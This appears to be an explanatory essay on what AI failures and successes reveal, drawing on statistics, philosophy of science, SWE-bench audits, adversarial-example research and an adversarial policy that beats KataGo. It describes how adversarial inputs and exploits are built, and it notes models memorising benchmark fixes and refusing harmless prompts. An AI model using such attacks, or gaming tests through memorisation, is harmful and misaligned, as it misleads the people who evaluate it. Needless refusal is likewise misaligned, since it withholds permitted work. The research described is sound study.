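# Do AI Failures Teach Us More Than AI Successes?

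## What a failure or a success can tell us

Researchers learn about an AI system largely by giving it a task, comparing its behaviour with a stated standard, and inferring something about the system from the result. Behaviour that meets the standard is a success, whatever process produced it, and behaviour that falls short is a failure. Many people think failures teach us more than successes. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey of the mistakes that language models make when they reason, opens with a line from Malcolm Forbes, "Failure is success if we learn from it", and cites psychological research on how people develop by studying what went wrong. The view is easy to sympathise with, because if a chatbot gets ninety-nine sums right and one wrong, anybody would want to look at the wrong one.

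Whether AI failures teach us more than successes depends on what we want to learn. We might want to know at least four things. The first is how the system works internally, meaning the representations and computations inside it. The second is what goals it has, and in particular whether it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The third is what it can do, which may differ from what it did on a given occasion. The fourth is how often it will cause harm, which is mostly what regulators and users want to know. Estimating that requires knowing how much the system was used as well as how many times it failed. For example, a mistake in addition could be good evidence of how a model adds but no evidence of how often it will harm someone.

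Whether a result counts as a success or a failure also depends on the standard someone chooses. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real open-source projects. A model writes a fix, and automated tests grade it. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) had project maintainers review fixes that passed those tests, and found that the maintainers would have rejected many of them. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem among social scientists who use language models to stand in for survey respondents. Some teams wanted the model to reproduce average opinion, others the spread of opinion, and others the views of particular subgroups or individuals. A model that does well by one of these measures may do badly by another, so researchers have to pick a measure before they can say whether models are good at simulating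 people.

### How much one answer is worth

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good traces its practical use to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking in 1941. Turing called it the factor in favour of a hypothesis. Multiplying the odds you held before the observation by this factor gives the odds you should hold after it. Good's example is a die that is either fair or loaded to land on six one time in three. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die, so each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded. Any other throw multiplies those odds by 4/5.

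Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem either by the right method or by a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on familiar data for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. Before testing, the two are equally likely. They nearly always give the same answer on ordinary items, but they mostly give different answers on a diagnostic test, which is a test where rival hypotheses about a system predict different results.

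| Item | Answer | Chance with right method | Chance with shortcut | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Correct | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.02 for the right method | 0.505 for the right method |
| Ordinary | Wrong | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3 for the shortcut | 0.75 for the shortcut |
| Diagnostic | Correct | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 for the right method | 0.905 for the right method |
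| Diagnostic | Wrong | 0.05 | 0.90 | 18 for the shortcut | 0.947 for the shortcut |

The popular view holds up very well on the ordinary items. One correct answer barely changes the odds. Good reckoned that the smallest change in odds human judgement can notice is a factor of about 5/4, and it would take eleven correct ordinary answers to produce a change that large. Cancelling a single wrong answer takes about 54, assuming the items are independent.

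But a correct answer on a diagnostic item is stronger evidence than a wrong answer on an ordinary one, with a ratio of 9.5 against 3, and it gives as much evidence as about 110 correct ordinary answers. So the choice of test can matter more than the outcome. The difference between the tests is even larger when averaged over outcomes, because failures on ordinary items are strong evidence but rare. If we measure evidence by the logarithm of the ratio, as Good does, and the model does use the right method, one diagnostic item gives on average as much evidence for that method as a little over 200 ordinary items.

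Some real successes have been this informative. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes 31 tasks from the benchmark that the company had judged almost impossible, but that its model GPT-5.2 solved anyway. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter named "edit_only" that the problem description did not explicitly specify, so a model would very probably have failed unless it had seen the published fix during training. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter. OpenAI then used another model, GPT-5, to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce original fixes or problem details from memory. The 31 solutions counted as successes on the benchmark, but they did more to discredit its scores than a few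 dozen failures would have done.

### Surprise and evidence

Failures attract attention partly because they are rare. In information theory, the surprise of an event, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one over its probability. For a model with 99% accuracy, a failure carries 6.64 bits of surprise, more than 400 times the 0.0145 bits of a success.

But a result can be surprising without being evidence about internals. Good illustrates the difference between information and evidence with Queen Anne. One might want information about her, but evidence about whether she is dead, because evidence always bears on some hypothesis. If the right method and the shortcut each went wrong on 1% of items, a failure would still carry 6.64 bits of surprise, but the likelihood ratio would be exactly 1, so the failure wouldn't help distinguish the two. A result can also be strong evidence without being very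 surprising. On the diagnostic items above, someone who gives the two methods even odds expects a correct answer with probability 0.525, so either result carries only about one bit of surprise but nearly settles which method is in use.

There are two better reasons than rarity to expect failures to be informative. First, developers train a model until it does well on ordinary items, so any hypothesis about its internals that is still worth considering must predict success on them, and ordinary successes cannot help us choose between those hypotheses. Second, errors vary more than right answers do. Any sound method gives 391 for 17 times 23, but an answer of 371 suggests a dropped carry, and 400 suggests rounding. This second reason applies only when somebody reads the wrong answers, which an accuracy score alone does not record.

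### Refuting and confirming

The philosophical case for the popular view goes back to Karl Popper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that his account of science rests on a logical asymmetry. No amount of experience can verify a universal statement, but a single genuine counterexample refutes it. For example, a million correct sums would not prove that a model always adds three-digit numbers correctly, but one wrong sum would disprove it.

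Popper still thought that a success counts when it comes from a risky prediction, one that could easily have turned out false. Einstein's theory implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which was highly improbable given Newtonian physics, and Eddington's observations in 1919 matched this prediction. In the terms used above, that was a success on a diagnostic item.

For claims about ability, by contrast, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. One good translation is enough to establish that a model can translate Welsh poetry, provided the model hasn't memorised it. Argyle and colleagues argue that a single success demonstrates a potential capacity, but a single failure is not enough to show that the capacity is absent. They list four possible reasons for a failure. The task may be beyond any language model, or only beyond the one the researcher chose. The model may have the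 capacity, but its safety training gets in the way, as when it refuses a harmless task because the prompt contains a racial stereotype. Or the researcher may have written a poor prompt. Argyle and colleagues warn against mistaking a bad prompt for a basic incapacity, and against spending months rewording prompts for a model that will never manage the task.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem raised the general form of this difficulty before Popper wrote. A hypothesis yields a prediction only together with other assumptions, such as those about the instruments and the surroundings, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of them or the hypothesis is wrong, but not which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with two planets. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, gave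 up the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they again kept the theory and proposed another planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Mercury's orbit was explained only later, by general relativity. Popper accepted that in practice one counter-instance is never enough to refute a theory.

When an AI model fails a test, the test itself is often at fault. OpenAI took 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required implementation details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected working code. Others checked for features that were not in the description. OpenAI recommended that developers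 switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but in July 2026 it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, turned Popper's idea of a risky prediction into a working requirement on evidence. Agreement between a claim and the data is weak evidence if the method would have produced it even if the claim were false. Mayo calls this "bad evidence, no test". A pass counts as evidence only if the test was severe, meaning that a flawed claim would probably have failed it. In the worked example, a shortcut model has a 3% chance of failing an ordinary item and a 90% chance of failing a diagnostic one, so only the diagnostic item is a severe test. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies the same rule to software. It treats the claim that an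 algorithm predicts what its makers intended, and not something else, as a hypothesis that must survive attempts at refutation, and it designs the test so that an algorithm would very probably fail if the claim were false.

Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, gives two reasons for thinking that severity and the likelihood ratio differ, although they seem to agree so far. One is that a likelihood ratio compares only the hypotheses that someone has put into it. A single white swan is infinitely better evidence for "90% of swans are white" than for "all swans are black", but it hardly tests the 90% figure. The worked example has the same weakness. A model that had memorised the diagnostic items would get them right about as often as a model with the right method, so the factor of 9.5 would not distinguish the two.

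The other reason concerns hypotheses that people invent after seeing the data. For any result, there is a rival hypothesis that fits perfectly because it makes that result inevitable. This should worry people who study failures, because they often start with a strange output and then look for an explanation. Bayesian philosophers, whom Mayo is answering, accept that the severity of a test doesn't change their measure of evidence, and many don't consider this a defect.

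Severity also has an awkward case. Newton's theory of gravitation passed many tests that general relativity would have passed equally well. On a strict reading, those tests were never severe, because Newton's theory was false and they had almost no chance of showing it. The sensible response is probably to specify which flaw a test is severe about, since the same test can be useless for detecting a different flaw. Mayo's wording allows this.

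### Matched comparisons and selection bias

A failure on its own can have many possible causes. A matched comparison rules out most of them by setting a success beside a failure that differs from it as little as possible, so that the difference points to a cause. *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can judge research proposals, took 100 proposals with sound methods and replaced the names of the datasets and performance measures with ones from an unrelated field, leaving the rest unchanged. GPT-5.4 approved 77.0% of the originals and 1.0% of the altered versions. If the model had ignored the methods, its approval rate should have stayed about the same, so the comparison also tested that explanation. The result does not show that the model would notice a subtler flaw.

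*EvalRx* (2026), a system for diagnosing the errors of AI models, labels the link between a signal and errors as observational if the two merely tend to occur together. Evidence from paired contrasts or controlled changes to the input can receive a higher grade. EvalRx also fixes the statistical test and the expected direction of the effect before running anything, which is a fair answer to the worry that explanations are invented afterwards.

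Selection bias is distortion that arises when the cases someone collected differ systematically from the cases that occurred. Studying each case carefully does not remove it. Mayo describes a model at Duke University that was said to predict which chemotherapy would suit a patient. More than 100 people joined clinical trials of it. According to a student who raised concerns, its developers had dropped over half of the original samples and kept those that fitted best. When outside researchers kept the training and test data apart, the model predicted no better than chance.

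Collecting only failures also distorts the evidence. In the worked example, a wrong answer on an ordinary item favored the shortcut three to one, because a model with the shortcut errs three times as often. If a collector keeps only the wrong answers, every entry is wrong whichever method the model uses, so the ratio drops to 1. Any remaining evidence is in what the errors look like. Published research can have the opposite bias, toward successes, and Argyle and colleagues urge journal editors to reward scholars for reporting failed attempts that would otherwise go unpublished.

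The two audits of SWE-bench Verified show how much the choice of cases can change a result. METR had maintainers review 31 fixes covering 27 problems and found only one problem where the automated grader had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI found faulty tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited. The audits counted slightly different things, but OpenAI had also looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests would be more common. It found about 82 faulty problems, which would be 16% of the whole benchmark if the rest were sound.

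## Adversarial images and right answers for wrong reasons

Image classifiers are networks that sort pictures into classes such as "dog" or "ship". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues described a way to make them fail. They took a photograph that a network classified correctly and searched for the small change to its pixels that most increased the network's error. The altered picture looked the same to a person, but the network misclassified it. A second network trained on different photographs could also misclassify it. Such a picture is called an adversarial example, which is an input altered slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. Failure is judged by what a person sees, so if the altered picture still looks like a dog to a person, any answer other than "dog" is wrong.

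In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that networks get adversarial examples wrong because of the same patterns that let them get ordinary pictures right. They report that earlier work tended to treat these failures as aberrations, caused by the huge number of dimensions in an image or by statistical accidents in the training data. On that earlier view, an adversarial example would reveal a blind spot but nothing about how the network recognises ordinary dogs.

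### Patterns that people cannot see

Their argument starts from a definition. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They rescale each feature so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1, and write the label y as +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it tends to agree with the label:

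E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

Here E is the average over all images. A feature is γ-robustly useful, or simply robust, if it still agrees with the label after the worst alteration δ that an attacker may make:

E[inf y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

The "inf" selects, for each image, the permitted alteration that does the most damage. Permitted alterations are usually too small for a person to notice. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ of zero or more.

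A linear feature is a weighted sum of pixel values. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed that its usefulness under attack equals its ordinary usefulness minus the largest shift the attacker can produce in it. If a feature has an ordinary usefulness of 0.8 and the attacker can shift it by 0.3, it keeps a usefulness of 0.5 and counts as robust. If the attacker can shift it by 1.5, its usefulness falls to −0.7 and it points to the wrong class.

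Ordinary training does not distinguish between these two cases. It adjusts a network to reduce its errors on the training pictures, and relying on a faint pixel pattern that predicts "dog" reduces them just as well as relying on a pair of ears. If such patterns exist in the data, we should expect networks to use them.

### Training on wrong labels

To find out whether they exist, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which every picture seems to have the wrong label. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour pictures in ten classes. For each training picture x they chose a target class t. Then they searched close to x for the picture that an ordinary trained network C would most readily classify as t:

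x_adv = argmin L_C(x′, t), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

L_C is the network's loss, which is low when the network confidently answers t, and ε is a small limit on the size of the change. They labelled the altered picture t. They picked t at random in one version of the training set and based it on the original class in another, so that every dog was labelled "frog" and every frog "horse". Then they trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on unaltered ones. They did the same with a restricted version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

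| Training pictures | Training labels | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Correct | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered | Random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered | Fixed target class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed targets give better evidence despite the lower score. A network could fit those labels perfectly by recognising dogs from their ears and labelling them frogs, but it would then do the same on the ordinary test and score close to zero. The network that scored 43.7% must have learned something in the altered dog images that real frog images also contain.

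The original network, C, very probably depends partly on these patterns for its correct answers. We know that C responds to them because Ilyas and colleagues chose each alteration to change C's answer. We also know that the patterns predict the right class in ordinary pictures because the new network used them there. The experiment does not show how much of C's accuracy depends on them, since the 43.7% measures only what a new network can learn from them.

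The decisive evidence here was a set of correct answers. Both the defect account and the account of Ilyas and colleagues predicted that C would call an altered dog a frog, so the likelihood ratio was about 1 and that error did little to distinguish them. The new network, trained only on such failures, succeeded on ordinary pictures, which was very improbable if the alterations were only noise. But researchers needed the failures to build the training set.

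The account also explains why one adversarial example often fools several networks, which researchers call transfer. Networks trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on pictures altered to fool one network, a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from those pictures.

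### Are the patterns real features?

One objection is that the new network might have learned from ordinary, visible features. With random labels, features such as ears start out unrelated to the label, but the alteration can push them very slightly towards the target class, and a network could learn from that shift. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a simple linear classifier on ten features that were provably robust. Trained on the randomly labelled set, it scored 23.5% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test. That accounts for at least a quarter of the new network's gain over guessing, given the network's total of 63.3%. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which is about the ImageNet figure.) Trained on the set with fixed targets, the same classifier scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so Goh found no leakage there and considered the main result plausible.

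The definition also has a flaw, because a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can count as useful and non-robust, although nothing in it is both fragile and predictive. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that such mixtures could not have produced their result. An attack would change only the useless part, so the new network would link the useful part to the wrong label and fail the ordinary test.

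Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. Ilyas and colleagues had tested the patterns' usefulness only in supervised learning, in which a network learns from labels. Li, Wang and colleagues added three methods that need no labels: matching different versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They trained networks with each method on pictures rebuilt to contain mostly robust or mostly non-robust features, then measured how well a simple classifier could use what the networks had learned. Each score is a fraction of the same method's score on natural pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score over the four methods was 0.791 for robust features but 0.307 for non-robust ones. The scores of Ilyas and colleagues, from supervised learning alone, were 0.854 for robust features and 0.823 for non-robust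 ones.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This seems fair, but it does not refute the original finding. Ilyas and colleagues asked how a classifier trained on labels gets its answers, and the patterns do help such a classifier predict labels. Li and colleagues add that the patterns carry less information about the pictures than the word "feature" suggests. Their evidence comes mostly from patterns taken from supervised networks, which might be expected to suit supervised learning best, although they report that patterns from the other methods also transfer badly.

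### Two kinds of adversarial example

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples carry no useful features at all. The method was to alter a picture so that it fooled one network while ten other networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, still classified it correctly. In symbols, the search minimised

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

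where f is the network under attack, the fᵢ are the other ten, t is the target class and y the correct one. These examples fooled their target 99.3% of the time, against 99.9% for ordinary ones. But they fooled a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, against 82.5%.

Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with fixed targets. A network trained on the ordinary adversarial examples scored 33.2% on the normal test. A network trained on the new ones scored 2.8%, and on 70.8% of test pictures it gave the shifted label, calling dogs frogs, as the defect account had predicted. The two sets of failures look the same to a person and fool the target network about equally often, so a researcher who looked only at the failures could not tell that they have different causes.

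Nakkiran also built a case in which the data contain no fragile patterns. The task was to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule solves this task and withstands very large alterations to the pictures. Nakkiran then trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of the training pictures, including those with wrong labels. Alterations about a ninetieth as large as those the simple rule withstands changed this network's answer on almost every test picture. Stopping training early produced a robust network. Here the failures came from overfitting, which means the network had fitted accidents of its training set.

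Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing the bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer between models and that training on them doesn't help a model classify ordinary images, which fits their explanation of transfer. Their reply seems right, but it leaves open how many adversarial examples come from useful features and how many from bugs.

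Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the training on wrong labels, which gave scores of 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. Then, for each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting point. They measured how far the four networks' average output moved between the original picture and the altered one, and divided this by the typical distance between real pictures of the two classes. A value near 1 means the alteration affected the other networks about as much as swapping in a real picture of the other class would. A value near 0 means it affected only the network under attack, and Crawford and colleagues call such examples adversarial bugs.

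The mixture depends heavily on the attack's strength. The table gives results for CIFAR-10. An attack strength of 1 means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by at most 1. Bugs are successful adversarial examples with a value below 0.10.

| Attack strength | Accuracy under attack, ordinary training | Bugs, ordinary training | Bugs, sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
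| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Someone who collected adversarial examples only at strength 8 would conclude that nearly all of them exploit predictive patterns, while someone who collected them from the same network at strength 1 would conclude that most are bugs. This is an unusual kind of selection bias, because the researcher makes the failures as well as selecting them, and the method used to make them determines what they seem to show.

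There is good evidence that the two kinds have different causes. Sharpness-aware training, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its own weights, removed many of the bugs. But the average change needed to disturb the predictive patterns stayed at 0.013, where 1 is the full range of a colour value. Adversarial training, which trains a network on correctly labelled adversarial examples, raised it to 0.051. The two kinds also react differently to small rotations, crops, flips and changes of colour. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time after such changes. Examples made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and the network returned to the correct answer in 85.7% of cases. Crawford and colleagues warn that the two kinds probably lie on a spectrum.

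Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly features used by a robust network, and found that ordinary training on them produced a fairly robust network. This robustness mostly disappears under stronger attacks. At strength 8, Crawford and colleagues measured 2.0% accuracy for such a network, against 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Li and colleagues had also found little robustness, and suggested that the data are not the only source of the weakness. Crawford and colleagues found that bugs made up only 9.6% of the successful attacks at strength 8, so they think the fragile features had come back, because robust features are partly built out of fragile ones.

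### Features that interfere with each other

None of this explains what inside a network makes it so sensitive. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. The idea came from interpretability research, which tries to explain networks' internal workings. Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested a link with adversarial examples in 2022.

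The mechanism is easiest to see in geometry. Suppose a network represents each feature as a direction in a space of internal values. Two directions in a plane can be at right angles, and then neither affects the other. A third direction has to overlap with at least one of them. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, then the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + the sum over all other features of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

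The sum is the interference, and it stays small in an ordinary picture because most features are absent. An attacker can increase it by switching on many features slightly at once. For example, if fifty features each overlap with "frog" by 0.1 and the attacker raises each by 0.1, every one adds only 0.01 to "frog", but together they add 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in a toy network trained to compress 100 features into 20 internal units and then reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how rarely each feature appeared, since a network can pack rare features more tightly. The network became more vulnerable as it packed more features into each dimension, except for a dip in vulnerability where features formed opposite pairs. Making the network more robust through adversarial training also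 reduced the packing.

Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence for a real image network, ResNet18, because nobody can yet measure or set superposition there. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the first one's internal values with a few active features at a time. The approximation was more accurate for robust networks, which suggests that they have less superposition. Adversarial pictures also activated more features than ordinary ones. Under the stronger of two attacks, they activated 2.8 times as many in the last layer examined. Gorton and Lewis say that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples, but that their experiments cannot show how much of the effect it explains.

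Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made a riskier prediction. In a small artificial network, they calculated from the geometry which alteration should work best, then ran a standard attack that searched for one without using that calculation. The two alterations pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical and random directions gave 0. When they gave the network enough dimensions to keep every class separate, 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial examples. These are fairly severe tests in Mayo's sense, because a wrong theory would very probably have failed them.

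They are harsh only about the small network. Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with an artificial bottleneck before the output. With a bottleneck of two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted the structure of successful attacks well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. The tight bottleneck cut accuracy on normal pictures from 89.3% to 58.7%, so the theory worked best on a network that classified much less accurately. Strong regularisation, a common way to keep a network's weights small, raised the correlation to 0.79 without any bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary.

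Their results also complicate the division into features and bugs. In the artificial networks, attacks transferred 98% of the time when the data forced every network into the same geometry, and 5% of the time when the data allowed their geometries to differ. So an adversarial example that fails to transfer might be an isolated bug or might exploit interference peculiar to one network. A test based on transfer, like the one Crawford and colleagues used, probably can't distinguish the two.

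In late 2026 some interpretability researchers began to doubt how much superposition there is. Part of the original evidence was that single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The best-known example was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers had misread this evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image network InceptionV1 seemed interpretable, which Cammarata blames on flaws in the network's design and weak tools. Cammarata reports that after ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis.

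*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, suggests something similar about language models. It examined what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. For example, one neuron promotes the word "John" both when the text calls for the name of a Gospel writer and when it calls for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron seems to mix software with scripture if judged only by what activates it, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases.

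How few neurons a model needs at once is less clear. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse and predictable units. Lewis, who co-wrote the superposition paper, also co-wrote this one. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) objects that the companion paper's sparsity figures come from a single model. Across 23 open models, inneratom-ai finds that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

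If Cammarata is right, one reason for believing in superposition becomes much weaker. The superposition account of adversarial examples could still be right, because it requires overlapping directions, not neurons that each serve two functions. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 internal values, and 1,000 directions cannot all be at right angles in 512 dimensions. It is still unknown whether that overlap causes most adversarial examples in ordinary networks.

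### A shortcut found by explaining correct answers

Researchers can also find a wrong reason without starting from a failure. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues did so in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The paper compares two classifiers that recognised horses in photographs about equally well, a deep network and an older statistical method called Fisher vectors.

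For individual correct answers, Lapuschkin and colleagues calculated how much each part of the picture contributed to the score for "horse" and drew the result as a heat map. The deep network's score came mainly from the horse and rider, but much of the older classifier's score came from a source tag, a line of text that a photographer had put in the corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection had this tag. When the researchers removed it from a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

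An accuracy score could not have exposed this shortcut, because the test photographs came from the same collection and carried the same tag, so using the tag improved the score. A database of the classifier's mistakes would not have helped much either, since the classifier relied on the tag in the pictures it got right. The shortcut would eventually have caused failures on photographs from elsewhere, but someone would then have had to guess that the cause was a missing line of text.

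The heat map alone would not have been conclusive, because, as *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) notes, some methods for visualising what networks do later turned out to be misleading. Removing and pasting tags gave much better evidence, because each test compared images that differed only in the tag. So a success suggested the hypothesis, and failures that the researchers deliberately produced confirmed it. The work on adversarial examples went in the opposite order, starting with failures that a success later explained.

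### Comparing mistakes item by item

Geirhos and colleagues wanted to know whether two systems solve a task in the same way. Accuracy cannot show this, because two classifiers can both score 90% and make completely different mistakes. Error consistency, the measure they used, is whether the two systems get the same items right and wrong more often than expected by chance.

If the two systems have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong should be

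c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ, compares this with the share actually observed, c_obs:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a κ of 1 means the two systems are right and wrong on exactly the same items. Two systems with 90% accuracy would agree by chance on 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Out of 1,000 items, each system gets 100 wrong, and both are wrong on 55 of the same items, compared with the 10 expected by chance.

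On normal photographs, people and the networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested both scored about 96%, which left few errors to compare. So they also used line drawings, silhouettes, and objects with the surface texture of something else. On 1,280 pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, people had an average κ of 0.331 with one another, while ResNet-50, a standard network, had a κ of only 0.068 with people. CORnet-S, which its designers had modelled on the brain, did no better at 0.066, although it led a benchmark of how well networks predict the activity of brain cells. Its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711, which means the two networks made largely the same mistakes.

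More accurate networks did not generally make more human-like errors. AlexNet, from 2012, had a κ of 0.080 with people on the same pictures, slightly higher than both newer networks. Across sixteen networks, higher accuracy on ImageNet went with more human-like errors on silhouettes and less human-like errors on normal photographs. It made no difference on line drawings or on pictures with conflicting textures. These results cover networks available in 2020 and don't show how newer image models would compare.

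Two systems with a low κ make unrelated mistakes, so they probably use different methods, but a high κ does not prove that two systems use the same method. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which always produce the same output by different procedures. Two different methods may also go wrong on the same pictures because those pictures are hard. The networks in the study had all learned from ImageNet, so some of their shared mistakes may come from the training data rather than a shared way of processing images.

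The measure needs a full record of right and wrong answers from both systems on the same items. A list of ResNet-50's mistakes wouldn't show whether people got the same pictures right, and without a record of correct answers as well, nobody could calculate how much agreement to expect by chance.

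## A Go program studied through its losses, a chess program through its best moves

Board games have a clear standard of success, because the rules decide who wins. The best programs play far better than any person, so their ordinary games contain few mistakes to study. One group of researchers trained an opponent to beat the Go program KataGo and then examined the games KataGo lost. Another group looked at strong moves by the chess program AlphaZero and tried to extract ideas that grandmasters could learn.

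### How KataGo loses

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board. An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is safe because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it, but can place only one stone per turn.

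KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates how promising each move is and how likely KataGo is to win. The search explores possible continuations, and each position it examines counts roughly as one visit. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's weights. The first adversary they trained tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule and ran the attack again. The second adversary took about 14% of the computing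 power that had gone into KataGo, and it found a different trick, which also worked with the rule switched off:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary is a bad Go player. Over more than 2,300 games on a public server, it ranked at about the level of a novice, and a novice on the research team beat it. KataGo's losses to it are therefore much more informative than losses to a stronger program, which would have shown only that better play is possible. A program that loses to a novice can hardly beat KataGo unless KataGo has a specific weakness.

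The adversary first places a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find.

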